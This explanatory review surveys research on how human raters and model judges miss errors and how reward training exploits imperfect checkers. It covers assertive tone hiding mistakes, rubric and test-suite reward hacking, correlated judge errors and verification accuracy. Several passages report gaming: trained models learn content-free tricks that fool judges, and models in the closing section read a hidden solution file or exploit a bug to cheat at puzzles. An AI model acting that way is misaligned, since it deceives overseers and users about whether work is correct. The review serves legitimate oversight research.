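Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, changed the instructions given to five existing models without retraining them. They told the models to write assertively, cautiously, in complex language or in simple language, or gave no instruction about style. The tasks were to summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do things. Crowd workers then marked errors in the answers without seeing the instructions.

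The researchers checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Instruction about tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers | Minimum share of faulty answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
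| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The last column follows from the other two if the researchers' sample was typical. Even if every answer the crowd workers marked as faulty was faulty, they found at most 2.2 of the 24.6 faulty answers in every 100 assertive ones, so they missed at least 91 per cent. When there was no instruction about tone, they missed at least 79 per cent, so most of the problem existed without the added assertiveness.

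The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each instruction, so the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 per cent amounts to about two answers. They also acknowledge that they weren't a neutral panel. The tone instructions changed the content too. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Wen and colleagues controlled better for differences in content on QuALITY, where they compared arguments for the same wrong option.

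Lack of time probably explains many of the missed errors. Hosking and colleagues told the workers to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia, but paid them £0.60 to check two answers for seven kinds of error. The median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers.

Another group of workers rated overall quality from 1 to 5. More assertive answers received higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. In an earlier experiment, a factual error lowered the rating much less than a refusal did. Hosking and colleagues also found what they call preliminary evidence that training on such ratings makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality, but the models differed in many other ways.

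### Recent studies of accepted errors

More recent studies measure how often people act on wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians with CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, and the researchers didn't plant its mistakes.

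Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But in the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer 31 times (64.6 per cent). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

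Relying on the citations was reasonable on average. CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of the questions where most of the physicians saw support in at least one source, compared with 65.8 per cent of the rest. But the physicians who saw support may have started out less sure of their own answers, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of model answers also relied heavily on the number of citations, along with length and formality.

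A better model would make fewer mistakes for physicians to catch. On questions from recent case reports, CORA scored 80.5 per cent with GPT-5 and 62.2 per cent with Llama 4. The physicians used only the Llama version, so the study doesn't show whether they would accept a larger or smaller share of a stronger model's mistakes.

Experiments with planted errors have found higher rates of acceptance. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants problems that tempt people towards a wrong first guess, along with an optional chatbot programmed to give either the correct answer or a confident-sounding wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In an experiment with 359 people, participants who opened the chat followed wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time and correct advice 92.7 per cent, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

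Some of those participants would have been wrong anyway. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports accuracy of about 46 per cent for people working alone and 31 per cent for those whose chatbot was wrong. This 15-point fall measures the harm better than the 79.8 per cent figure, although it includes problems on which participants never opened the chat.

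People may check least when a wrong answer agrees with their intuition. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants were right 67.2 per cent of the time when the model's answer was right and 24.6 per cent when it was wrong. On the questions the model got wrong, they spent about eight seconds less and were more confident in their answers. The researchers suggest that people's own first guesses on these questions may also have been wrong.

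Specialists sometimes do much better. In a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of the responses from AMIE, a medical model. The researchers conclude that cardiologists supervising the model identified its fabrications most of the time, and that combining the two led to fewer errors overall. The cardiologists described many of the fabrications as mild, such as an assumption about a patient's sex. Some were easy to check against the patient's records, such as a heart abnormality that was not in the scan report.

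### Persuasion and accepted errors

Studies of persuasion measure how much people change their opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the human experts had chosen their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. But a true argument can also change someone's mind, so a larger change of opinion doesn't imply that more people accepted something false.

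The researchers suggest that the AI systems had an advantage because they supplied more information, and did so faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A reader with a fixed amount of time can check a smaller share of a longer message, so the same advantage could help false claims go unnoticed. The experiment didn't measure this effect.

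### Paid judges and short tasks

Most of these studies used paid participants, short tasks and questions with known answers. Researchers need known answers to count the errors that participants accept, but this excludes the open questions on which checking is hardest. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a model's output may also be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which makes errors hard to count.

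Payment affects how much people check. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct verdicts, whereas Kirchner and colleagues paid for completed work and never told the contractors whether they were right. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a 2026 experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the chosen questions. People who could consult the model answered 9 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 27 per cent for people who could not. Financial incentives raised the 9 per cent to 16, so carelessness explains part of the loss but probably not all.

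People who work with the same model for months might learn where it tends to go wrong, or they might come to trust it and check less. Each physician saw only 16 of CORA's answers, and Kirchner and colleagues limited their main group to four hours of work to prevent learning and fatigue. Their month-long pilot comes closest to repeated use, but because everyone saw the rounds in the same order, its results don't distinguish changes in the judges from changes in the model.

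## Training against model judges and partial tests

Human judges are too slow for most current training. The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Judging them all in that time, at one minute each, would have taken more than 10,000 full-time workers. Developers therefore leave most judging to software or other language models.

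Reflection used several kinds of automatic judge, including a language model that compared answers to science questions and web searches with reference answers. This kind of judge may accept an answer that hedges between several possibilities if one of them matches the reference, so Reflection capped the length of answers. The judges were also inconsistent. If the reference was 3.5 m/s, they might accept or reject 351 cm/s, so Reflection rewrote questions to specify units and precision.

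Because reports and spreadsheets have no single right answer, a language model scored them against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A typical false positive is credit for a criterion the work only partly meets. Reflection used test suites for programs, but these can accept faulty ones, such as the earlier function that fails on lists of negative numbers.

### Test suites that accept some wrong programs

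Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the false positives of an existing test suite, whereas many experiments on reward hacking plant faults in the reward. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and a later project, MBPP+, added about a hundred more to each. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the tasks for 400 steps, rewarding programs for passing the original tests in five runs and the extra tests in another five, with everything else the same. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both groups on 292 new tasks. Zhang preregistered the study, recording the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

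About 15 per cent of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests failed the extra ones. Some of these programs were correct and failed because the extra tests had faults too. Zhang classified all 2,821 failures under written rules and found real errors in 47.6 per cent of them, with a 95 per cent interval of 36 to 60. Under the first version of the rules, the figure was 69 per cent. It took four versions of the rules and a person's rulings on individual tasks to decide which programs were wrong, even though the programs were short and had a hundred tests each.

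Rewarding these programs did little measurable harm. The models trained on the extra tests solved only 0.20 percentage points more of the new tasks, with a 90 per cent interval of −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points, and the upper bound on the loss was 0.75. This doesn't show that the effect was zero, and a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain from training, which was only about 2 points on these tasks.

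The wrong programs didn't become more common during training either. Zhang found no increase in 800-step runs with two other small models, although the analysis of one model would probably have missed a rise of four points. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the tests selected mistakes the models already made and that the models did not learn to exploit the tests.

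The training algorithm helps explain this. Zhang used GRPO, the group-comparison algorithm from Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments. A wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so GRPO favours neither when a group contains both. It reinforces only wrong programs when every rewarded program in a group is wrong, which happened in about 12 per cent of the groups with any reward. In the bluffing experiments, by contrast, the model could always earn a reward by giving up.

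The null result may not extend to larger models, longer tasks or other kinds of error. Zhang cites earlier work in which models tolerated random mistakes in up to 15 per cent of verdicts, because such mistakes average out. A test suite's mistakes don't average out, because it accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments in which planting systematic errors like these sometimes made training collapse.

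### Unmet criteria and missing criteria

A rubric can reward a poor answer because the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models from different companies served as a reference panel and had no influence on training.

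Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They then measured the share of these credits that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
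| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These figures are shares of what the judge accepted, not false positive rates. Part of the rise may come from real improvements running out, which would increase the wrong share of new credits even if the number of wrong credits stayed the same. But the weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

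Zhang found no such growth. One possible reason is that a program can't score higher than a pass, whereas an answer can keep gaining credit as material is added. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained larger models, used language models as judges and set longer tasks, so comparing the two studies doesn't show which difference is responsible.

The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. Suppose a criterion asks for a drug's maximum daily dose and why exceeding it is dangerous. A judge might accept an answer that gives only the dose, treat "follow the label" as stating the dose, or accept a general discussion of side effects. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the split among the three groups was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors come from rubric judging itself rather than the blind spots of a particular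 model. However, OpenAI made both judges, so similar training could also explain the resemblance.

The stronger judge did not prevent problems caused by criteria missing from the rubric. When the panel members compared medical answers, they preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8 per cent of prompts if they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent if they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

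About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9 per cent concerned errors or unwanted content. During training the answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. A judge could apply every criterion correctly and still reward these answers. The evidence that the rubrics caused this change is correlational, since the researchers didn't retrain the model with different rubrics. They also trained each main configuration only once, and the panel's judgments may be wrong.

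Consulting three leading models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely the model is to write the same answers without it. In the runs with the weak judge, this difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it, so it did not show that the panel's score had peaked.

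### Changing the criteria during training

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a model using its own ability to judge. They first had a model with 4 billion parameters write several stories for each prompt, compare every pair and choose the story that won the most comparisons. GPT-5.2 judged the chosen stories better than the model's single attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. This is a generation-verification gap in the sense that the model could pick better stories than it typically wrote.

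During training, a frozen copy of the original model compares pairs of stories on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of comparisons it wins against other stories for the same prompt. Every 100 steps, the researchers add a criterion, give it half the total weight, and divide the rest equally among the earlier ones. Comparisons can still separate good stories from better ones after absolute scores are near their maximum. Changing the criteria gives the model less time to exploit any one of them.

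With a fixed rubric, the training reward kept rising while the trained model's win rate against the original levelled off at 55 to 65 per cent. The new method's win rate reached about 75 per cent by step 1,300, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Human evaluators preferred the new method's stories to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time. On another writing benchmark, however, the new method scored only slightly higher than the fixed rubric (80.9 against 80.3), while the original model scored 77.0.

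Fiction is a favourable case because pleasing the reader is much of what the developers want, whereas a medical answer can please the reader and still be wrong. Motwani and colleagues report a 14.6 per cent improvement on HealthBench, but about three quarters of that benchmark's weight also goes to criteria that reward the presence of content, so a higher score could hide some of the losses that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The frozen judge also keeps its original blind spots, so a new criterion helps only if the judge can identify which answers meet it.

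Other methods change the rubric in simpler ways. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at every step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

### Predicting which weaknesses a model will exploit

Training can reward a wrong answer only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured both frequencies before training and multiplied them. With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2 per cent of answers and fools the judge 60 per cent of the time is rewarded about three times per step. One that fools the judge 90 per cent of the time but appears in only 0.5 per cent of answers is rewarded about once.

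The researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems, with judges that compared its answers with a reference. They studied 14 known types of trick, none of which contained real mathematical work. The model almost never produced these tricks, so the researchers first added examples to its training data. At least one trick became common in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the trick with the highest product was the first to become common. The judge's false positive rate alone correctly identified the first trick in only 6 of those runs.

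In six further runs with two tricks each, predictions recorded before training were right every time. The method doesn't predict what happens afterwards. In some runs, a second trick that had earned few rewards at the start later replaced the first.

Models exploited the judges only on hard problems, although the judges accepted the tricks equally often on easy ones. Standard GRPO gives a rewarded answer more influence on training when few other answers in its group are rewarded. On the hard problems, where the judges accepted about a fifth of answers, each successful trick had about 2.6 times as much influence as on the easy ones. Harder problems can therefore encourage exploitation even if the judge doesn't make more mistakes on them.

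A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, one was right on 97.9 per cent of ordinary answers and the other on 93.3 per cent, but the more accurate judge was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems and the other in only one of three.

Zhang audited test suites in a similar way, sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running both sets of tests on them. Tasks with more false positives in the audit usually had more false positives rewarded during later training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Both audits require a way to recognise the errors in advance, which was the extra tests for Zhang and a list of known tricks for Lyu and colleagues. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a rubric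 judge to identify when exploitation begins.

Tricks with no mathematical content are easy to remove. A judge with only half a billion parameters, built to compare answers, accepted each one on at most 0.4 per cent of problems, and no model learned to exploit the judge. A developer can also write a rule against a known trick, but when Lyu and colleagues blocked the first trick to become common, another replaced it.

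Zhang's wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and a search for signs of hacking found none. Even a judge that ignores meaningless text would have to run more tests or reason through the code to reject them. Similarly, rejecting a false medical claim requires knowledge of medicine or time to look the claim up.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often add a second judge to catch wrong answers that the first one misses. If each judge misses a fifth of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent get past both. But if the second judge misses three quarters of the wrong answers that the first one missed, 15 per cent get past both.

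Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of five-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would choose the same option 65 per cent of the time: 64 per cent when both are right and 1 per cent when both make the same mistake. If they actually agree 79 per cent of the time, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.4. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

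Nine models judged other models' written answers without a reference answer, and gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84. For example, one judge from the Qwen family estimated that a smaller Qwen model was right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. Accuracy explains part of the correlation, since better models also tend to resemble the judges more, but a correlation remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so replacing both the judge and the model it judges with better ones may not make their errors more independent.

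Choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee a better check. In an exploratory part of Zhang's study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro each judged programs written by both models, all of which had passed the original MBPP tests. Neither was a reliable judge. In all four combinations of judge and author, the judge ranked a correct program above a wrong one only 59 to 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Neither model judged its own programs detectably worse than the other model judged them, though the two might still miss different errors.

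For Beam's software tasks, Reflection combines tests that run the code with an extra judge that reads it to look for reward hacking. Because these checks work differently, they may miss fewer of the same problems than two similar language models would.

Reflection used models from the same family to write and judge tasks for professional work. The company therefore had a model from another family vote on the accepted tasks, and kept only about 42 per cent of them. The second model clearly applied a different standard, but the rejection rate doesn't show how many of the rejected tasks were faulty.

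## Measurements of checking as tasks get harder

Lyu and colleagues' models exploited their judges only on hard problems, although the judges accepted the tricks just as often on easy ones. "Hard" in that experiment meant that the model rarely reached the right answer. Researchers also use the word in other senses, and a result for one sense may not hold for another:

- Few models solve the task, or they solve it in few of their attempts.
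- People need a long time to do it.
- The output is long, so there is more of it to check.
- A judge can test less of the output, because there is no answer key, experiment or program to run.

Multiplying two 50-digit numbers by hand takes a person a long time, but a computer does it instantly. A one-sentence forecast about the year 2050 takes seconds to write, and nobody can test it for decades.

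As tasks get harder in any of these senses, checking may take more work, the false positive rate may rise for a fixed amount of checking, or models may exploit their judges more often. These can change separately. For example, a judge who spends twice as long on each answer may keep the false positive rate constant.

### How high accuracy can hide false positives

A checker's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right. If most of the answers are correct, a checker can have high accuracy and still accept almost every wrong one.

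For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three leading models of the time (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) write step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematics experts marked all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions and judged 58 per cent correct. They marked a step as wrong if it contained an error, lacked justification or relied on an earlier wrong step.

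Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models judge the same work. GPT-5 accepted 94.4 per cent of the correct steps and 21.3 per cent of the wrong ones. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, accepted 98.2 per cent of the correct steps and 85.9 per cent of the wrong ones. Suppose both kept these rates on easier work, where 950 steps out of 1,000 are correct:

| Checker | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Accuracy | False positive rate |
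|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 933 of 950 | 43 of 50 | 94.0% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5 | 896 of 950 | 11 of 50 | 93.6% | 21.3% |

GPT-4.1 would have slightly higher accuracy, although it would let through four times as many mistakes.

Accuracy is also misleading when researchers compare easy tasks with hard ones. With GPT-4.1's rates, a checker would be 94 per cent accurate when 95 per cent of the steps are correct, 63 per cent accurate when 58 per cent are, and 31 per cent accurate when 20 per cent are. Its accuracy would fall even though it accepted the same share of wrong steps each time.

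Many studies therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, which doesn't depend on how many answers are correct. On these steps it is 56 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 87 per cent for GPT-5. But it combines two kinds of mistake, and only the false positive rate shows how often a checker accepts a wrong answer.

Even if a checker's false positive rate stays constant, a larger share of the answers it accepts will be wrong on harder tasks. Suppose a checker accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. If a model gets 60 answers out of 100 right, the checker accepts 54 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, so 18 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model gets only 20 right, the checker accepts 18 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, so 57 per cent are wrong.

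*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines a checker's benefit, or "verifier gain", as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the model's original accuracy. For 144 pairs of models, this gain predicted how much accuracy improved when one model produced up to ten answers, stopping once the other accepted one. In the example above, the gain is about 22 percentage points on the easier task and 23 on the harder one, but more than half of the answers the checker accepts on the harder task are wrong.

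### Fifteen models across a range of difficulty

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the most systematic measurements of how checking changes with problem difficulty. GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters attempted 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language, with 64 attempts per problem. The study measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across all 15 models. Each model then judged a sample of answers from all 15 without an answer key, writing out its reasoning before each verdict.

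On harder problems, the checkers rejected more of the correct answers. Their false positive rates showed no clear trend.

According to Zhou and colleagues, the extra rejections occur because a model often solves the problem itself and compares its own answer with the one it is judging. On hard problems its own answer is more often wrong, so it rejects a correct answer that doesn't match. To test this, the researchers had a second model examine GPT-4o's reasoning. In 39.1 per cent of the cases where GPT-4o had rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake.

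The same habit may help explain why the false positive rate didn't rise. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the checker gets 17. It rejects the correct answer, but it also rejects a wrong answer of 15, which lowers its false positive rate even though it hasn't found the mistake that led to 15. A steady false positive rate on hard problems is therefore weak evidence that the checker can still find the mistakes in wrong answers.

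On multiple-choice questions, this habit can make a checker worse than chance. With three options, a checker that always chooses a wrong one rejects every correct answer and, if wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, accepts half of the wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy is 25 per cent, while random guessing gives 50. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50 per cent on the hardest reasoning questions.

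Two more checkers, the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, reason at length before giving a verdict. Like the others, they rejected more of the correct answers as problems got harder, but unlike the others, they also accepted more of the wrong ones. They judged answers from the same 15 models, so the answers alone don't explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to an advantage on easy problems, where longer reasoning makes errors easier to find. Leading models now also reason at length, so these two are probably better guides to current checkers than the original 15, but they come from a single model family.

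### When a better solver is a better checker

Developers often choose a strong model as a checker because they expect a model that can solve a problem to judge answers to it well. Zhou and colleagues found that this depends on difficulty:

| Average success rate on the problems | How balanced accuracy changes as the checker gets better at solving them |
|---|---|
| 10 to 30% | Levels off at about 65% in mathematics and barely changes in the other subjects |
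| 40 to 50% | Rises steadily |
| 80 to 90% | Rises steadily until the checker solves about 90% of the problems, then much faster |

On mathematics problems with an average success rate of 20 to 30 per cent, Qwen3-32B solved about 60 per cent and Qwen2.5-72B about 40 per cent, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70 per cent when checking solutions. On the easiest problems, two models that solved almost everything differed by about 10 points in checking. Zhou and colleagues suggest that some models can solve a problem but cannot spot a subtle mistake in another solution to it.

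The plateau on hard problems may not be permanent. Even the best of these checkers solved only about 60 per cent of those problems, and the researchers suggest that reliable checking requires a higher success rate. A current model might solve most of them, which would make them easy for that model. The results therefore apply more to checking near the limit of a model's ability than to any fixed set of problems.

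Replacing a weak checker with a stronger one brought little benefit on the hardest problems. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter answers to mathematics problems, each raised accuracy by 10 points or less on the hardest ones. The gains were similarly small on the easiest problems, where there were few mistakes to remove.

### Errors made by stronger models

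The false positive rate depended more clearly on which model wrote the answer than on how difficult the problem was. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics solutions, it accepted 32 per cent of the wrong ones by Llama-3.1-8B and 83 per cent of those by Qwen3-32B, a much better solver. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's mistakes weren't concentrated on harder problems.

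Zhou and colleagues compared existing models and found that weak ones contradicted themselves, made arithmetic mistakes or failed to give a final answer more often than stronger ones. A stronger model might instead overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong conclusion. Wen and colleagues saw a similar change when RLHF made arguments for wrong answers more consistent.

Part of the increase from 32 to 83 per cent may instead be because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to related families. Lu and colleagues found that checkers accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern with nearly all their checkers.

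People tend to give their hardest tasks to their strongest models. In practice, a checker may therefore face both harder problems and subtler mistakes, even if difficulty alone has little effect on its false positive rate.

### Checking competition mathematics

Some models that did well on an older test of checking did badly on Pandit and colleagues' newer test. On both tests, a model had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The score was the harmonic mean of its success rates on faulty and correct solutions, which is low if either rate is low. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58 out of 100 on the older test and 2.5 on the newer one. On the newer test, it recognised almost every correct solution but found the first error in only 1.3 per cent of the faulty ones.

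The newer test has harder problems, but its solutions also come from stronger models, and more of its questions require a proof instead of a single answer. Any of these differences could explain the drop. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about a polynomial but proved it for only one input. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the step, but the human graders rejected it.

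Pandit and colleagues also asked whether checking is easier than solving. For each solution by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, they calculated the share of steps that were correct. They then had the same model judge the steps and calculated the share of its verdicts that were correct. The share of correct verdicts was usually higher, which they take as a sign that checking tends to be easier.

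This comparison favours checking, because a model that accepts every step gets the same score for checking as for solving. If six of its ten steps are correct and it accepts all ten, it scores 60 per cent on both. Rejecting just one wrong step, and no correct ones, would raise its checking score above its solving score. The share of correct steps also overstates how well a model solves problems. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

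Verdicts on whole solutions provide a better comparison. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely correct. GPT-5 accepted 36 of those (86 per cent) and 10 of the 158 faulty ones (6 per cent), so it judged 92 per cent of all the solutions correctly. That total again overstates its ability, because rejecting every solution would have scored 79 per cent, but the gap between the two acceptance rates shows that GPT-5 could distinguish correct solutions from faulty ones. Recognising a correct solution to these problems therefore seems easier for GPT-5 than writing one. GPT-4.1 accepted 80 per cent of the faulty solutions, so the same can't be said of every model.

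GPT-5 may have rejected some faulty solutions for the wrong reason. When Pandit and colleagues asked it to identify the first wrong step in each faulty solution, it succeeded in 63 per cent of them. The models that wrote the solutions also had not been trained to get past GPT-5, so its false positive rate might be higher after such training.

The test also shows how length can affect checking. GPT-5 accepted 21 per cent of wrong steps but only 6 per cent of faulty solutions, partly because every step that relies on a mistake also counts as wrong, so an early mistake gives the checker several chances to reject the solution. Longer solutions also give it more chances to reject correct work. If GPT-5 accepted each correct step independently 94.4 per cent of the time, it would accept only about 59 per cent of correct nine-step solutions. It accepted 86 per cent of correct solutions of all lengths,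 which suggests that its wrong rejections tend to be concentrated in a few solutions.

Using more computation to reason for longer reduced errors. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, from low to high increased its score on individual steps from 61 to 75, again using the harmonic mean. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts brought no meaningful improvement. These results show that more computation can improve checking, but not how quickly the amount needed grows with difficulty.

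### Puzzles, matrix products and facts

Lu and colleagues compared nine kinds of task, using 37 models from seven families. Models generally checked answers more accurately on the tasks they were better at solving. But on sudoku, two sets of mathematics problems and a logic puzzle called 3SAT, checking was more accurate relative to solving than on the other tasks, and checkers improved the results more.

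A 3SAT puzzle contains many short conditions, such as "A is true, B is false, or C is true", and solving it means finding values that satisfy all of them. Every known method can take exponentially long on some puzzles, but checking a proposed solution takes only one pass through the conditions, which is why 3SAT is in NP.

Multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers, was different. Lu and colleagues say that a checker has no comparable shortcut for a matrix product, but Freivalds' algorithm is one. It tests whether *AB* = *C* by choosing a random column *r* of zeros and ones and comparing *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. Each test detects a wrong *C* at least half the time, so ten repetitions miss a wrong product less than once in a thousand. For two 100-by-100 matrices, ordinary multiplication takes a million multiplications of individual numbers, while ten repetitions of the check take at most 300,000.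 The advantage is much smaller than for 3SAT and disappears for small matrices. A checker benefits only if it uses this method instead of multiplying the matrices again.

Questions about specialised knowledge also gave smaller gains. Lu and colleagues argue that confirming a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as supplying it, but Davidson and colleagues found that this isn't always so. They tested models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families on facts from 2002 to 2024, and used the amount written about a subject as a rough measure of how often it appeared in the models' training data. Share prices had the most coverage, basketball scores less and winning lottery numbers the least.

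Models could neither recall nor recognise facts that had very little coverage, and could do both for facts that had a lot. In between, they recognised facts that they couldn't reliably recall. For National Basketball Association games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50 per cent of the time, but it accepted 80 per cent of true scores and rejected 88 per cent of false ones.

Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with two people who disagree about a score, one of whom is right. If the two ask GPT 5.4 to check both claims, these rates imply that it would accept only the right score 70 per cent of the time, only the wrong one 2.4 per cent, both about 10 per cent and neither about 18 per cent. Checking is more useful than recall here, but it would leave more than a quarter of such disputes unresolved.

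The false positive rate also depends on which wrong answers are being checked. In a test based on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs, models had to reject false claims that a song held a certain rank in a given week. They rejected fewer of these claims when the song had held that rank a week earlier or later than when it was another song chosen at random from the top ten. A checker that does well on arbitrary wrong answers may therefore do worse on the near misses that a capable model produces.

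More reasoning didn't reliably help. At higher reasoning effort, OpenAI's models became more likely to accept both true and false statements, and their overall accuracy changed little. The Gemini models became less likely to accept statements. Longer examination clearly helped on the competition problems, where a model can find a gap in a proof by working through it, but more thinking won't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a basketball score.

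### Exploitation in harder games

These studies measured how well checkers perform, not how often models exploit them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measured exploitation directly by planting opportunities to cheat in text-based games. The model had access to an imitation file system containing source code with an exploitable bug and a hidden file with the solution. Software recorded every time the model read the hidden file or used the bug, so nobody had to judge whether it had cheated.

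Roth and colleagues tested five models on the word puzzle Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the sliding 15-puzzle, each at five levels of difficulty. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, the Tower of Hanoi by adding disks, and the 15-puzzle by shuffling the tiles more. Each model played ten times at each level of each game, for 750 runs in all. For most models and games, the share of runs with cheating increased steadily with difficulty.

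The individual rates are imprecise: if a model cheated half the time, ten runs would typically give a rate within about 16 points of the true one. The trend shared across models is therefore more informative than any one curve. Harder games might also last longer, giving the model more time to come across the hidden file. This could affect the results for the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, but it is less likely to explain those for Wordle, where the harder versions allowed fewer guesses.

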